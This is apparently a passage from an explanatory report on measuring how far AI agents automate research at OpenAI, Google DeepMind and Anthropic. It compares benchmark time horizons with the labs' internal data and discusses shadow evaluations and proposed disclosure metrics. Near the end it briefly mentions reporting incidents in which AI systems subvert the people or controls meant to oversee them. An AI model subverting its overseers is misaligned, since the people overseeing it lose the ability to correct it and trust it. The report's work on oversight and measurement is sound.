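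Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind executive, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement, in the weak sense, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His claim can be consistent with the October report, since AI could have contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed. But the October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

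In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with benchmark forecasts of the longest tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. An extrapolation from ECI scores to METR's time horizon gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This was 133 times the figure Naam derived from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes).

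The twelve-minute figure is consistent with OpenAI's report that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. An agent can finish nearly half of three-hour tasks and still fail more than a fifth of half-hour tasks.

Part of the 133-fold gap arises because the extrapolation uses the best available models rather than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using. When Naam matched the models, the gap shrank but was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Naam argued that benchmark tasks are clearly defined because a program has to grade them, while real work is messy.

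Impossible requests may also explain some of the gap, an objection that Naam acknowledged. Researchers sometimes ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it cannot reach, or to reproduce a result that was never real. If a tenth of requests are impossible, agents must succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds at only 80 percent. An 80 percent horizon measured on real requests can therefore stay short, and grow slowly, however capable the agents become. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much work researchers can safely hand over, but weaker evidence about how quickly the agents are improving.

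### Can agents do open-ended research?

Most tests of AI research ability use narrow tasks with a checkable result, such as making a program run faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduced a different test, called a shadow evaluation. An agent works independently on the central question of a good paper that has not yet been published, and that paper's authors then grade its work.

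With this method, the agent cannot have seen the answer in its training data, and the graders are authors who have spent months on exactly this question. The usual alternative is blind peer review of AI-written papers, but reviewers are overworked and often disagree. A drawback of grading by authors is that they may be too hard on an agent that approaches the problem differently than they did.

The study covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its conclusion is the title of the accompanying article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result is consistent with complaints from OpenAI's interviewees about agents' research judgment and with METR's finding that AI at Anthropic assists more than it works alone.

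Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. That trend will probably continue, and cost is one likely reason. To find out how long a task takes people, an evaluator has to pay people to do it, and timing five experts on a single 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work.

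### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, OpenAI's public models | Benchmark points gained per year | About 15 to 19 in 2026 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Benchmark points per year, relative to the company's earlier pace | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's automation index | Share of research and development work that Claude leads, weighted by human working time | 26% |
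| Google DeepMind's code figures | Share of code changes that people steer or contribute to | About 88% |
| OpenAI's unassisted success | Share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish alone | 46% |
| Naam's comparison | Length of task that agents finish 80% of the time | About 12 minutes at OpenAI, 9 at Google |
| Shadow evaluations | Authors' grades for agents' work on their own research question | Agents fall short |

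Google's 12 percent, Anthropic's 26 percent and OpenAI's 46 percent are shares of different things, so they can't be used to compare how much work AI does at each lab. One lab could produce all three numbers at the same time. A task that Claude completes and an engineer approves counts toward Anthropic's 26 percent, but if the engineer corrected it once, Google could count the same change among the 88 percent that needed people. OpenAI's figure excludes any work its researchers chose not to delegate.

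None of the three is a measure of speed, either. A lab may progress much faster by tripling its chips without automating anything, or hand all of its documentation and routine testing to agents and see no change in its models. METR's estimate and the ECI do measure speed, but they don't identify its cause. The most useful evidence would combine both kinds of measure for the same lab over the same months.

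### What companies could publish and outsiders could check

Chan and colleagues designed their proposed metrics to be read together because no single one perfectly tracks automation or its effects. They consider three relatively easy for companies to collect: the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power, and the capital share, which is the share of the research budget spent on things like chips instead of people. OpenAI's comparison of agent use with labor costs resembles the capital share but uses list prices instead of actual costs.

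Companies could also run AI research evaluations and staff surveys separately for safety and capabilities work, to see whether AI is speeding up one more than the other. Randomized trials would answer this better but take much more effort. For oversight, Chan and colleagues recommend starting with records of what AI systems have permission to do and how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. Counting the past AI errors that human review missed would take the most work. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its output.

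Outsiders can check some of this without a company's cooperation. They can test public models, and Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate headcount and the distribution of computing power from public sources. Outside groups could also design common surveys and time-tracking software for labs to use, which would make the labs' results easier to compare.

For more sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry totals. These systems could cover computing power, capital share, high-stakes uses of AI, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people or controls meant to oversee them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Naam called Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence irresponsible and urged the labs to compete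 on transparency, with OpenAI's reports as the standard. A sensible minimum for such arrangements, suggested by METR's terms at Anthropic, is that a company may redact secrets, but the evaluator may always disclose that material was redacted and whether the conclusions depend on it.

Data on a lab's headcount and computing power would help a lot in explaining a change in the ECI. Suppose a lab's models start improving 1.4 times as fast. Agents may have had little to do with it if the lab also doubled its staff and tripled its chips, but they become a much more likely cause if both stayed flat.
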